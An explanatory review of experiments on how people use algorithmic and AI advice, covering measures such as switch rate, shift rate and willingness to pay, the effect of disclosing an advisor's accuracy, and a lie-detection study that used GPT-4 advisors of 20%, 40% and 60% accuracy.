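# Advisor accuracy, disclosure and the choice to consult an algorithm: the laboratory evidence

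## What the experiments measure

Advice-taking experiments study how people respond to an advisor's answer to a question they must also answer themselves. When the research concerns algorithms, the advisor is a computer program, which may be a trained AI model, a statistical formula, or just a routine that averages other people's guesses. Participants do a task with a right answer, such as guessing a man's weight from a photograph, and usually earn more money for better answers.

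The experimenter controls how accurate the advisor is and what participants know about its accuracy. Advisor accuracy is how often the advisor's answer is right or, for numerical questions, how large its average error is. Telling participants that figure is called quality disclosure. In a black-box condition, participants are not given the figure, so they can only compare their own guess at how often the advisor is right (believed accuracy) with how often they would be right alone (own accuracy). The experiments test whether people use good advisors more than bad ones and whether disclosure changes that. The answer depends partly on how "use" is defined, and papers measure it in several ways.

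### A typical session

Most of these experiments follow the judge-advisor design, which researchers usually credit to a 1995 paper by Sniezek and Buckley. The participant (the "judge") answers a question alone, sees the advisor's answer, and then gives a final answer.

Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, ran a fairly standard version of the experiment online with students of Osaka University. Each student saw graphs of twelve months of prices for an unnamed American stock and forecast the price 30 days after the graph ended. After ten forecasts, the student saw the same ten graphs again with an algorithm's forecast and submitted a final one. Students did this for two rounds, one in which they had to choose between their first forecast and the algorithm's, and one in which they could submit any number. The bonus depended on the final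 forecast for one of the twenty graphs, drawn at random. A perfect forecast earned 200 points, each percentage point of error took off 10, and each point was worth 6 yen. A forecast that missed by 5% therefore earned 900 yen, on top of a flat 500 yen for taking part.

Experimenters need the first answer as a baseline to distinguish participants who took the advice from those who would have given the same answer anyway. The bonus gives participants a small financial incentive to follow good advice and not accept bad advice. Because one graph in twenty counted, each extra percentage point of error on a graph reduced a student's expected payment by 3 yen.

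### Consulting, following, handing over, paying

A session like this measures only one kind of use, since the advice appears whether or not the participant wants it. Papers that speak of people "using" an algorithm may mean any of four choices:

- consulting: choosing to obtain the advice, before seeing it;
- following: adopting the advice once it is on the screen;
- handing over: letting the algorithm's answer count in place of one's own, often without knowing what it will be;
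- paying: giving up money to get the advice.

Suppose a participant answers 20 questions and can ask an algorithm for free advice on each. She asks 18 times, so she consults it on 90% of the questions. It disagrees with her in ten of those cases and she changes her answer once, so she follows it in 10% of disagreements. She then turns down an offer to let the algorithm answer the next 20 questions for her, and says she would pay at most a penny for each piece of advice. These choices are consistent, since she may enjoy having her answers confirmed but trust her own judgment when the algorithm disagrees.

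Real participants come apart in similar ways. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, asked people who were forecasting geopolitical events which kind of advisor they preferred. They preferred humans for politics and algorithms for economics, but these preferences had no effect on how far the advice moved them. In an investment experiment that Holzmeister and colleagues published in 2023, clients were readier to delegate to an algorithm than to human experts. Yet, as Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, point out, those who did delegate would pay about as much for one as for the other. (Holzmeister's team did not ask the people who refused to delegate, so the comparison covers only the willing.)

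The choice of measure may even reverse a study's conclusion. In *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, Harvey and De Baets report that some studies have found that people prefer algorithms before they get feedback on outcomes and human judgement afterwards, while others have found the reverse. The two sets of studies used different forecasting tasks and different measures. In one set, participants chose between forecasts, and in the other they revised a forecast after receiving advice. Harvey and De Baets suspected that the difference in measures explained the conflicting results.

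### Switch rate and shift rate

When answers come in categories (lie or truth, one diagnosis or another), researchers measure how much participants follow advice by the switch rate, the share of answers that a participant changes to match the advisor's. The rate depends on whether it is calculated over all answers or only those that first differed from the advisor's. For example, a participant might work through 30 problems and give a first answer that matches the AI's on 18 and differs on 12. If they switch on 6 of those 12, the switch rate is 20% over all answers and 50% over the disagreements.

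*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) and *Adjust for Trust* (2025) both calculate the switch rate only from cases where the participant initially disagreed with the AI, which makes sense because nobody can switch to an answer they already hold. Agreement, the share of final answers that match the AI's, is a cruder measure. For the same participant it is 24 out of 30, or 80%, but in 18 of those 24 cases the participant already agreed with the AI. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) reports both measures and treats switching as the stricter one. A low switch rate in one paper and a high agreement rate in another can describe the same behaviour.

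*Adjust for Trust* also splits the disagreements by whether the AI was right. Its over-reliance score is the share of wrong AI answers that the participant adopted, and its under-reliance score is the share of right ones that the participant rejected. Both scores depend on whether the AI turned out to be right, which the participant may not have been able to tell when deciding. One of the AI assistants in that study was right 71% of the time. Someone who would be right 60% of the time alone, and cannot tell the assistant's good answers from its bad ones, does best by switching to its answer every time, but would then get an over-reliance score of 100%. Defining reliance by expected monetary payoff avoids this problem. Under that definition, people over-rely when they use advice more than would maximise their expected payoff, and under-rely when they use it less.

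For numerical estimates the usual measure is the shift rate, which psychologists also call weight on advice:

shift rate = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a participant first guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, sees advice of 163, and settles on 152, they have moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so the shift rate is 9/20, or 0.45. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and fully adopting it gives 1. The rate is undefined when the first guess equals the advice. It falls below 0 when someone moves away from the advice and rises above 1 when someone overshoots it. Many researchers reset those values to 0 or 1.

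A bigger problem is that averaging hides how individuals respond. A mean shift rate of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone moves halfway towards the advice, or from one in which half ignore it and half adopt it fully. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues) pooled more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies to separate these cases. Compromise was the most common response and full adoption was fairly rare, but the mix varied widely, and in some studies participants rejected the advice more often than they compromised. The response format also affects what the mean measures. In the round where Tse and colleagues made students pick one forecast or the other, every shift was either 0 or 1, so the mean shift rate is the rate at which students switched.

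### Getting people to state an honest price

Willingness to pay is the highest price a participant would pay for the advice. It is harder to observe than a switch because participants have a reason to understate it if they must pay the price they name, and can name any price if they will never have to pay. Economists avoid this problem with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, proposed in 1964. The participant states a maximum price, and a computer then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the stated maximum, the participant buys the advice at the drawn price. Otherwise there is no sale.

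Hanaki and colleagues had participants bid for advice in a stock-forecasting task where a forecast earned 20 points minus one for each percentage point of error. A computer drew a price between 0.1 and 10 points, all equally likely, and participants who had bid enough bought the advice at that price. For a participant who expects to be 9% off alone and 5% off with advice, the advice is worth 4 points. If she bids 7 and the computer draws 6, she pays 2 points more than the advice is worth to her. If she bids 2 and it draws 3, she misses a purchase that would have left her one point better off. At any price outside the gap between her bid and her true value, the false bid changes nothing. Bidding falsely can therefore hurt her but never help, because her bid affects whether she buys but not the price.

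Participants often find the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) mechanism baffling. Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, recommends presenting it as a long list of simple choices between the item and a sum of money that starts at one cent and rises by a cent per row. The participant names the point at which they would switch to the money, and the experimenter carries out one randomly drawn row. In an experiment by Brown and Healy, participants answered truthfully when each row had its own screen but not when the whole list appeared on one, although their answers were still right on average. Bids are probably safer evidence that people value one advisor above another than that they value either at exactly 4 points, and any claim that people overpay depends on those exact values.

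Few studies have put a price on advice. Hanaki and colleagues cite a review of 84 experiments on algorithm aversion, all of which provided the advice for free.

### What an experimenter can disclose

Experimenters can tell participants how accurate an advisor is. Tse and colleagues told some students that the algorithm's forecasts missed by 4.9% on average and others that they missed by 18.4%. Experimenters can also explain the algorithm's workings, meaning how it reaches its answer, or show its confidence in one particular answer, which may be high even when the advisor's overall record is poor. Participants might also learn the advisor's identity (a machine, an expert or a fellow student) and the interests of whoever owns or employs it, for example whether a financial expert earns more when the client does.

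In practice, information about how an algorithm works is hard to separate from information about its accuracy. One well-known study described its algorithm to participants as a "sophisticated model, put together by thoughtful analysts". This description gives no accuracy figure, but people who read it are likely to form a view of the algorithm's accuracy. The term "black box" also causes confusion, since many authors use it for an algorithm whose workings are hidden, and participants can still be shown the accuracy of such an algorithm.

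### Aversion, appreciation and the missing variable

The experiments on accuracy grew out of a debate about whether people treat advice differently when it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. Since the 1950s, psychologists had noticed that experts resented the idea that a simple formula could predict better than they could. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this attitude algorithm aversion, after finding that people avoided an algorithm once they had seen it make mistakes. Researchers soon applied the term to a broader claim, that people give an algorithm's advice less weight than equally good advice from a person.

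Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested the broader claim and found the opposite. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received advice of 163 pounds. Half read that the advice came from an algorithm, and half that it was the average estimate of earlier participants. The mean shift rate was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the people. Participants also shifted more toward the algorithm when they forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted whom a stranger would find attractive (0.38 against 0.26). Academic researchers who were offered a cash prize for accurately predicting that last result expected participants to shift more toward the human advice.

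People chose the algorithm less often when the alternative was their own estimate. Logg and colleagues had 403 people choose, before making any estimate, whose answer would determine their bonus in a task about airline traffic. The algorithm was the choice of 88% of those who could otherwise use another participant's estimate, but only 66% of those who could otherwise use their own. Both groups were equally confident in the algorithm, but people rated their own estimates above a stranger's. Some of what earlier work interpreted as distrust of machines may therefore have been attachment to one's own opinion, which would make people resist advice from any source. This also affects how to interpret switch rates, because a participant who refuses to switch is always choosing their own answer over the advisor's.

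People can show appreciation in this sense and still use the algorithm far too little. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues described the human advisor as one person drawn at random from 314 and the algorithm as drawing on the estimates of all 314. By their reckoning, participants should have moved their own estimates halfway towards the person's and all the way to the algorithm's. Participants actually moved 0.24 of the way to the person's estimate and 0.34 of the way to the algorithm's. They relied on the algorithm more than on the person, but fell further short of the recommended shift with the algorithm (by 0.66, compared with 0.26 for the person).

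These experiments leave the effect of accuracy open, largely by design. To isolate the effect of the label, researchers hold the advice constant, and the advice they use has tended to be very accurate. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, asked people to count the crowd in a picture, and in their first two experiments the advice was always the exact answer. When the advice is always better than the participant's own estimate, relying on it more always improves the answer, so the data cannot show over-reliance.

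Tse and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found that most gave participants no information about the algorithm's accuracy, and that those that disclosed it used only algorithms designed to outperform humans. A few studies, including one on X-ray screening of luggage, had varied the accuracy but mostly left participants to work it out from the results. In *Do We Use Relatively Bad (Algorithmic) Advice?*, Daschner and Obermaier similarly criticise researchers for seeking ways to increase the use of algorithmic advice while largely ignoring the risk that people will use advice worse than their own judgement.

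In Bogert and colleagues' third experiment, half of the suggested crowd sizes were double the true size. Participants gave these less weight, by about 11 percentage points when the advice was labelled "crowd" and 14 when it was labelled "algorithm". They were not told how accurate the advisor was, but they could see that the number looked too big for the photograph. Spotting an implausible answer is a different skill from judging how far to trust an advisor that is right, say, 60% of the time. Testing that judgment requires advisors of different accuracy, including some less accurate than the participants, with the accuracy figure disclosed to some people and withheld from others.

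## When advice is worth taking, and when disclosure should matter

To judge whether people rely on an advisor too much or too little, experimenters need to know what someone who cared only about the money would do. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, worked this out for an experiment on lie detection. Participants read transcripts of an old television game show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person, and guess which one is telling the truth. They then see an AI's guess and submit either that or their own. A right answer on one randomly drawn transcript earns $3 and a wrong one earns nothing, so participants maximise their expected pay by submitting whichever guess is more likely to be right.

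### The rule

The model needs three probabilities: own accuracy (p_i), advisor accuracy (p_a) and believed accuracy (p_e). It assumes that participants know p_i.

When the advisor's accuracy, p_a, is disclosed, participants should follow the advisor if p_a is greater than their own accuracy, p_i. In a black-box condition, where the advisor's accuracy is not disclosed, they follow if the accuracy they expect from the advisor, p_e, is greater than p_i. Those who follow will be right p_a of the time, whatever they expected.

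If people don't know an advisor's accuracy, improving it should not change how many follow the advice, only how well the followers do. If accuracy is disclosed, improving it should increase use, with each person switching from ignoring the advisor to following it once its accuracy exceeds their own. Someone who is right 35% of the time should ignore an advisor that is right 30% of the time, but follow one that is right 40% of the time just as readily as one that is right 90% of the time. Use across a group will rise more gradually because people's own accuracies differ.

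### When disclosure changes the choice

Disclosure replaces p_e with p_a in the comparison. It changes the decision only if p_i lies between the two, and it is then worth the gap between p_a and p_i. Bhattacharya and colleagues list eleven possible orderings of the three probabilities, including ties, which fall into three groups:

| Effect of disclosure | Orderings | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
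| No change (5 cases) | p_e and p_a both above p_i, both below it, or both equal to it | None |
| More use (3 cases) | p_e < p_i < p_a, or the same with one tie | p_a − p_i, if the person would otherwise have kept their own answer |
| Less use (3 cases) | p_a < p_i < p_e, or the same with one tie | p_i − p_a, if the person would otherwise have followed |

Suppose a participant who is right 35% of the time on her own expects the AI to be right 55% of the time. She should follow the AI whether its true accuracy is 60% or 40%, so disclosing either figure wouldn't help her, even though 40% would mean she had been much too optimistic. Disclosure helps only if the true figure is below 35%. If it is 20%, for example, she goes back to her own answers and raises her accuracy from 20% to 35%, which adds 45 cents to her expected bonus if this is the transcript that counts.

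The accuracy people lose by acting on a mistaken belief about an advisor does not depend on the size of the mistake. Someone who expected 36% from the 20% advisor would lose the same 15 points as someone who expected 95%. Small errors can matter too. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who believe that an AI with a 65% success rate succeeds 70% or 60% of the time. Those who overestimate it may rely on it too much, while those who underestimate it do more of the work by hand. Under the simple rule, errors of that size affect only people whose own accuracy lies between the AI's true success rate and the rate they believe.

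### An example with three options

Averages hide what happens when the participant and the advisor disagree, which is the only time following makes a difference. Suppose there are three options, the participant is right 35% of the time, the two make their errors independently, and each wrong answer is equally likely to be either of the two wrong options. Over 100 questions, the expected results with a good and a bad advisor are:

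| | Advisor right 60% of the time | Advisor right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 21 | 7 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 13 | 26 |
| Only the advisor right | 39 | 13 |
| Only the participant right | 14 | 28 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 13 | 26 |

The participant and the good advisor disagree on 66 questions. The advisor is right on 39 of these (59%), the participant is right on 14 (21%), and neither is right on the other 13. Switching every time gains 39 right answers and loses 14, for a net gain of 25, the difference between the advisor's 60 right answers overall and the participant's 35. The best switch rate over disagreements is therefore 100%, even though about four in ten of those switches lead to a wrong answer.

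This participant is barely better than chance, so in a black-box condition they cannot detect a bad advisor from how often it disagrees with them. They disagree with the good advisor on 66 questions and with the bad one on 67.

The bad advisor names the truthful contestant only 20% of the time, while random guessing would be right a third of the time. Each of the other two contestants has a 40% chance of being the truthful one, so the advice is evidence against the contestant it names. A person with no view of their own could pick at random between the other two and be right twice as often as the advisor.

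The participant in the example can do slightly better still by keeping her answer when the bad advisor disagrees with her and switching to one of the options neither of them chose when it agrees. Her original answer is right 42% of the time when they disagree (28 of 67), but only 21% of the time when they agree (7 of 33). This strategy gets 41 questions out of 100 right, compared with 35 alone. It only works if she knows how bad the advisor is and can submit any answer she likes. Bhattacharya and colleagues' participants had to choose between their own guess and the AI's, so the best they could do with this advisor was to ignore it.

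### What advice is worth in money

If a participant must choose between their own answer and the advisor's, the advice is worth the bonus multiplied by p_a − p_i, or zero if p_a is lower. All of this value comes from cases where the two answers differ. In the example, the good advisor is worth 25% of $3, or 75 cents, on the transcript that counts. Only one transcript in five counts, so the advisor is worth 15 cents per transcript before the draw.

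Informative advice can still be worthless if it never changes the participant's answer. Suppose the participant is right 45% of the time and the advisor 40%. The advisor beats chance, and its agreement should make her more confident. But when they disagree, she is still more likely to be right (of every 100 questions, she alone is right on 27 and the advisor alone on 22), so she never switches and earns what she would have earned without the advice. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) states the general principle that information has no instrumental value if it does not affect a choice, and that a very small amount of information can change the choice only of someone who was already indifferent.

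The same reasoning also gives the value of disclosure. Suppose a participant who is right 35% of the time on her own thinks the advisor is equally likely to be right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. Without disclosure, she follows the advisor and expects to be right 40% of the time, the average of the three. With disclosure, she would still follow the advisor if the figure were 40% or 60%, but would rely on her own answer if it were 20%. Her only gain comes from that last case, which raises her expected accuracy to 45%. Disclosure is therefore worth five percentage points to her, or 15 cents on a $3 bonus.

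### People who misjudge their own accuracy

In practice, people compare the advisor's accuracy with what they think their own is. If the participant who is right 35% of the time believes she is right 65% of the time, she will ignore an advisor that she knows is right 60% of the time, and lose 25 percentage points of accuracy. Disclosure cannot help her because it corrects only her estimate of the advisor's accuracy, not her estimate of her own. But her overconfidence can also help her, because it would stop her from following a black-box advisor that was right only 20% of the time.

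This may help explain who gains from AI advice. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, describes an earlier image-classification experiment in which less able participants benefited more. Among participants of equal ability, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy also benefited more. In Martin's analysis of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, the link between low unassisted accuracy and improvement with AI became stronger, and statistically significant, after controlling for how well the radiologists' confidence matched their accuracy. These results are roughly what one would expect from the rule, because the weakest people have the most to gain from advice but need to know that they are weak.

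A person's own accuracy also varies from question to question. Suppose someone is right 75% of the time on the easy half of a test and 35% on the hard half, and the advisor is right 60% of the time on both. Following the advisor on every question gives a score of 60%, but following it only on the hard half gives 67.5%, which is better than the person or the advisor could do alone.

In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), participants whose self-confidence the researchers had calibrated were more likely to side with the more confident party when they disagreed with the AI. Their final answers were more accurate than both the AI's (75%) and their own first answers (78%), though the accuracy of those first answers left little room for improvement. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two ways a participant can lose money: following the advisor too often or too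 rarely overall, and failing to tell when to follow it.

### When both make the same mistakes

The numbers in the three-option example depend on independent errors, but the rule does not. Suppose the 60% advisor is right on every question that the participant gets right. When they disagree, she is never right and the advisor is right on 25 questions, so following it still gains 25 correct answers. The number of disagreements falls from 66 to 45 if the wrong answers are still evenly spread. A participant who always follows the advisor would then have a lower switch rate over all answers, even though she trusts it just as much.

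Overlap between human and AI errors matters more when people can combine the advice with their own judgement, as they do with numerical estimates. In simulated investment decisions, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that combining human and AI judgements helps most when their errors are negatively correlated. At a correlation of 0.8, the combination beat the human expert alone only if the expert's signal was noisier than the AI's.

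People may also fail to notice the overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats agreement with the AI as independent confirmation, even though both drew on the same evidence. Economists call this correlation neglect. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can make a person less accurate with an AI than without one. The harm can be small. A worker who is right 76% of the time alone might use an AI that is right 65% of the time and shares 95% of its evidence with her. If she gives the AI full weight, her accuracy drops to about 75% by the paper's formula.

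Kong and colleagues also estimated how 643 people combined their own knowledge with an AI's answers to multiple-choice questions. AI assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, although people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight that a fully rational person would. In a simulation, correcting their trust added about 2.6 points with the stronger model, GPT-4o, and almost nothing with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, so the accuracy lost to the same degree of distrust can depend on the advisor.

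### Aversion to unknown odds

Under the rule, only the average of a person's beliefs about a black-box advisor's accuracy matters. Someone who is sure that the advisor is right half the time should act the same way as someone who thinks its accuracy could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, with an average of 50%. But many people dislike unknown odds, a tendency called ambiguity aversion. In experiments based on the Ellsberg paradox, most people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mix, even when they can choose which colour to bet on.

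In one standard theory, maxmin expected utility, ambiguity-averse people judge each option by the worst odds they consider possible. Suppose a participant is right 35% of the time on her own and thinks the advisor's accuracy is between 30% and 70%. She would judge the advisor by the 30% and keep her own answer. If she learned that the true figure was 50%, she would follow the advisor and raise her expected accuracy by 15 percentage points. In the basic model, disclosure would not change her choice, because she already expected 50% on average. Ambiguity aversion therefore implies that people are less likely to use an advisor whose accuracy is undisclosed, and that disclosure can increase use even when it only confirms their expectations.

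A milder version of the theory also gives some weight to the best case. Under this version, the participant would refuse to follow the advice only if she put more than seven-eighths of the weight on the worst case. If her own accuracy were 0.45, the threshold would be five-eighths. Moderate aversion should therefore matter mainly for people who were already close to indifferent.

The prediction also assumes that people are surer of their own odds than of the advisor's, which is doubtful on an unfamiliar task. And people may avoid unknown odds because someone else knows them. In *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, Chen points out that this is the case in a typical Ellsberg experiment, and that it makes sense to be wary of betting against a better-informed party. When Chen removed this information gap but kept the odds unknown, subjects preferred the ambiguous bet. In a black-box condition,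 the experimenter usually knows the advisor's accuracy and does not reveal it, so participants could be reacting to the same kind of gap.

*Hard-to-Interpret Signals* (Epstein and Halevy, 2023) tested how people respond to information of unknown reliability. Subjects in Toronto bet on the colour of a ball from an urn that was equally likely to hold nine red balls and one black, or nine black and one red. They valued the bet before and after seeing a clue. For one group, the clue pointed to the majority colour 70% of the time. For the other group, the rate was either 90% or 54%, and subjects did not know which, or how likely each was.

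Someone who updates correctly should value the bet after a favourable clue and after an unfavourable one at amounts that average out to its value before the clue. Among the 129 subjects whose answers were coherent enough to analyse, 50% of those with the known clue came close to doing so, compared with 32% of those with the unknown one. The share whose average fell below the starting value, which Epstein and Halevy interpret as aversion, was higher with the unknown clue (32%, compared with 20%), but so was the share whose average was above it (36%, compared with 30%).

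How far subjects moved is more relevant to following advice. After an unfavourable clue of unknown reliability, 64 of 69 subjects reacted less than they should have if both levels of reliability were equally likely. With the clue of known reliability, those who missed the benchmark split almost evenly between reacting too much and too little. Subjects made less use of the clue of unknown reliability, but Epstein and Halevy note that they may have thought it was probably the weak kind. In the model, that would be a low p_e without any aversion to unknown odds.

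Liang (2020), in *Learning from unknown information sources*, gives another reason to doubt the ambiguity-aversion explanation. Liang's subjects also under-reacted to sources whose accuracy might be high or low, compared with the benchmark of treating them as sources of medium accuracy. But how a subject reacted to these sources was unrelated to how the same subject valued bets with unknown odds, so people who dislike Ellsberg's unknown urn won't necessarily ignore a black-box advisor.

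In *Ambiguous Reliability and the Weight of Advice*, Nguyen (2026) registers an experiment that tests the connection with an AI advisor. Participants estimate the calories in photographed meals, see the AI's estimate, and revise their own. Some read that the AI was accurate in 80 of 100 test cases, and others that it was accurate in 65 to 95. Nguyen predicts that the range will lower the shift rate for ambiguity-averse participants and raise it for those who like unknown odds, so the average might barely change. Nguyen plans to recruit 300 people by the end of December 2026 and warns that a null result could just mean that the sample was too small.

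## Lie-detection advisors of three qualities, disclosed and undisclosed

In the lie-detection experiment for which they built their model, Bhattacharya and colleagues gave each of 545 people an AI advisor that was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. They told about half of them how accurate their advisor was.

They conclude that disclosure protects people from bad advisors and makes little difference when the advisor is good. People did switch less often to a poor advisor once they knew it was poor, but it is much less clear whether this made them more accurate. The largest losses came from people mostly ignoring the best advisor, even when they knew how good it was.

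### Three people who claim to be the same mountaineer

The transcripts come from the first season of *To Tell the Truth*, which ran on American television from 1956 to 1959. In each game, three contestants claimed to be the same person. The host read out a signed statement of true facts about that person, four judges questioned the contestants, and each judge voted for the one they believed. The two impostors could lie, but the real person had to answer truthfully. Every wrong vote earned the contestants $250 to share, so even the real person wanted to be disbelieved and had reason to give short or incomplete answers. Contestants who fooled all four judges won about $333 each, or roughly $3,500 in 2024 money.

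In one transcript, the contestants all claim to be William Hackett, an army captain who has climbed to the highest point on five continents. Each gives an answer that makes him look like an impostor. When a judge asks how high Mount Whitney is, Number Three says 20,000 feet, while the others say 14,400 and 14,496, which are both close. Number Two calls the steel spikes that climbers drive into rock "Tetons" (they are pitons, and the Tetons are mountains in Wyoming). Number One describes a Sherpa as a person from Nepal "who is a god". Speech-recognition software produced the transcripts, and although the researchers checked them by hand, "god" may well have been "guide".

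The researchers chose an old game show because few people have any stake in which contestant is the real mountaineer, whereas judgements of political news would also have reflected participants' loyalties. They transcribed 195 games and kept 132, dropping those in which most of the judges explained their votes by something they had seen or heard, such as a tan or an accent, and those in which the judges gave no clear reason. They also renumbered contestants at random to make the answers harder to look up.

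### One model, three advisors

GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, picked the right contestant in 74 of the 132 games, or 56%. Hazra and Majumder developed the method before working on the advice experiment and describe it in *To Tell The Truth* (2023). GPT-4 went through a transcript one exchange at a time and labelled each answer according to whether it contradicted the signed statement and whether it seemed ambiguous, overconfident or half true. It then read the labelled transcript and chose a contestant.

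In Hazra and Majumder's own test, on 150 games, this method was right 39.3% of the time. The show's judges, who could see and hear the contestants, were right 41.3% of the time, and GPT-4 without the labelling step did about as well as random guessing. The advice experiment used 132 games and left out many that had depended on looks or voices, which probably made the task easier for a model that could only read. Bhattacharya and colleagues put the judges' accuracy on those 132 games at about 44%. These figures don't measure how well current models perform, and the experiment did not depend on them, because the researchers set each advisor's accuracy by choosing the transcripts.

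The 20% advisor's set had one game drawn at random from those GPT-4 had got right and four from those it had got wrong. The 40% advisor's set had two right and three wrong, and the 60% advisor's had three right and two wrong. The three advisors are therefore the same model on three different sets of five game transcripts, and everyone with a given advisor read the same five.

The disclosed figure was for those same five transcripts. Participants with the best advisor read that the AI had found the real person in three of the five sets in front of them, "a 60% accuracy rate". Anyone who followed the AI all five times was therefore certain to get exactly three right. People usually know less about an advisor, because even a good record on past questions leaves some doubt about the next ones.

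### What participants did and earned

The researchers recruited Americans on Prolific, an online platform for paid research, and randomly assigned them to six groups of about 90, one for each combination of advisor and disclosure. Participants first guessed the real person in all five transcripts, rated their confidence in each guess from 0 to 100, and rated how hard each transcript was. They then learned that an AI had made guesses too. The disclosure groups also learned how many it had got right. For each transcript, participants saw the AI's guess next to their own and submitted one of the two.

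Everyone who finished received $4.25 and could earn up to $5 more. Of the $5, $3 depended on the final answer to one randomly drawn transcript. Up to $1 depended on how well the participant's stated confidence matched the result, and the remaining $1 was for predicting how hard other people would find the transcript and how the participant would rank among others.

The confidence payment used a quadratic scoring rule. A participant who says she has a chance c of being right earns about 1 − (1 − c)² dollars if she is right and 1 − c² if she is wrong. At 50% she earns 75 cents either way. Her expected payment is highest when she reports what she believes, but the penalty for exaggerating is small. Someone who is right 35% of the time and reports 62% earns about 7 cents less on average than if she reported 35%.

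The results for the six groups were:

| Advisor accuracy | Disclosed? | First answers right | Answers switched | Final answers right | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 30.1% | 21.5% | 25.5% | −4.6 |
| 20% | Yes | 25.5% | 13.6% | 25.1% | −0.4 |
| 40% | No | 39.8% | 24.3% | 37.5% | −2.2 |
| 40% | Yes | 41.8% | 17.1% | 44.0% | +2.2 |
| 60% | No | 37.4% | 24.9% | 47.9% | +10.4 |
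| 60% | Yes | 36.2% | 22.9% | 46.2% | +10.0 |

In the black-box groups, people switched to the AI's guess at nearly the same rate whether it was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time (22%, 24% and 25%, differences small enough to be chance). The model predicts this for people who can't tell the advisors apart. When the AI's accuracy was disclosed, the rates were 14%, 17% and 23%, so people switched to the best advisor's guess more often than the worst's.

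Disclosure cut switching by about 8 points for the 20% advisor, 7 for the 40% advisor and 2 for the 60% advisor. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that disclosure affects the use of poor advisors but not of good ones, because the drops for the two weaker advisors are statistically significant and the drop for the best one is not. That conclusion requires the drops to differ, and the evidence that they do is weaker. After controlling for confidence and perceived difficulty, they estimate that disclosure reduced switching by about 7 points more for each of the weaker advisors than for the best one, but neither difference is significant (p = 0.12 for both), so disclosure could have made people slightly warier of all three.

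Across all the advisors, people in the disclosure groups switched 18% of their answers, compared with 24% in the black-box groups. Their final answers were right 38% of the time, compared with 37% in the black-box groups. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference in switching, but it could explain the difference in accuracy.

### Too much of the bad advisor, too little of the good one

The switch rates in the table are shares of all answers. Converting them to shares of disagreements requires an assumption. If participants made their errors independently of the AI's, they would have disagreed with it on about 65% of transcripts. On that assumption, the switch rates over disagreements were roughly:

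| Advisor accuracy | Undisclosed | Disclosed | Payoff-maximising rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 21% | 0% |
| 60% | 38% | 35% | 100% |

The last column applies to a participant of average ability. People who knew the advisor's accuracy responded to it in the right direction, but they moved from 21% to 35% when they should have moved from 0% to 100%.

Underusing the good advisor cost participants nearly three times as much as overusing the bad one. Participants who overused the undisclosed 20% advisor lost 4.6 percentage points of accuracy compared with keeping their own answers, worth 14 cents on the transcript that counted. Those with the 60% advisor gained 10 points by using it, but could have gained about 23. They missed out on 12 points (36 cents) without disclosure and 14 points (41 cents) with it.

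People gained from the 60% advisor's advice whether or not they knew its quality, which Bhattacharya and colleagues call the "good" effect. However, participants who knew that the AI had three of the five answers right averaged 2.3 correct answers, and they could have got three by submitting the AI's guess every time.

### Both expected to be right 60% of the time

On their own, participants were right 35% of the time, slightly more often than chance, but their average stated confidence was between 60% and 66% in all six groups. They also didn't notice which transcripts they judged less accurately. They rated the three sets as about equally difficult, and in the black-box groups they were more confident about the 20% advisor's set (65% confidence, 30% correct) than about the 60% advisor's set (60% confidence, 37% correct).

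Some of this overconfidence may come from the confidence slider, which started at 50. A participant with no idea which of the three contestants was real should have moved it down to 33, but stood to lose little by leaving it alone. But participants' guesses about which quarter of the group their score would fall in also suggest that they overrated themselves. These guesses averaged just over 2, where 1 is the top quarter and 4 is the bottom. Correct guesses would have averaged 2.5.

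Participants expected the AI to do about as well as they did. At the end of the experiment, the black-box groups estimated how many of the AI's five guesses had been right. The median estimate was three for every advisor, and the means were 2.7 for the 20% advisor, 2.8 for the 40% advisor and 2.9 for the 60% advisor. By then participants had seen all five of the AI's guesses next to their own, but had learned almost nothing about its quality from the comparison.

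Across the three groups, expectations averaged 56%, the same as GPT-4's accuracy over all 132 games. Participants as a group had a good idea of how well this AI did. They overestimated the 20% advisor because the researchers had selected transcripts on which the AI mostly failed, and nothing in the black-box condition revealed this.

Participants badly overestimated their own accuracy. Someone who knew she was right 35% of the time and expected the AI to be right 56% of the time should have followed it on every transcript. If everyone in the black-box groups had done so, their final answers would have been right 40% of the time on average, instead of 37%. Participants with the 20% advisor would have done worse, however, so their overconfidence helped them by making them follow it less often.

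Overconfidence also explains why disclosure did so little to increase consultation of the best advisor. People who believe they are right 60% of the time have no reason to prefer an advisor with 60% accuracy. Telling them the advisor's accuracy only confirmed what they already thought of the AI.
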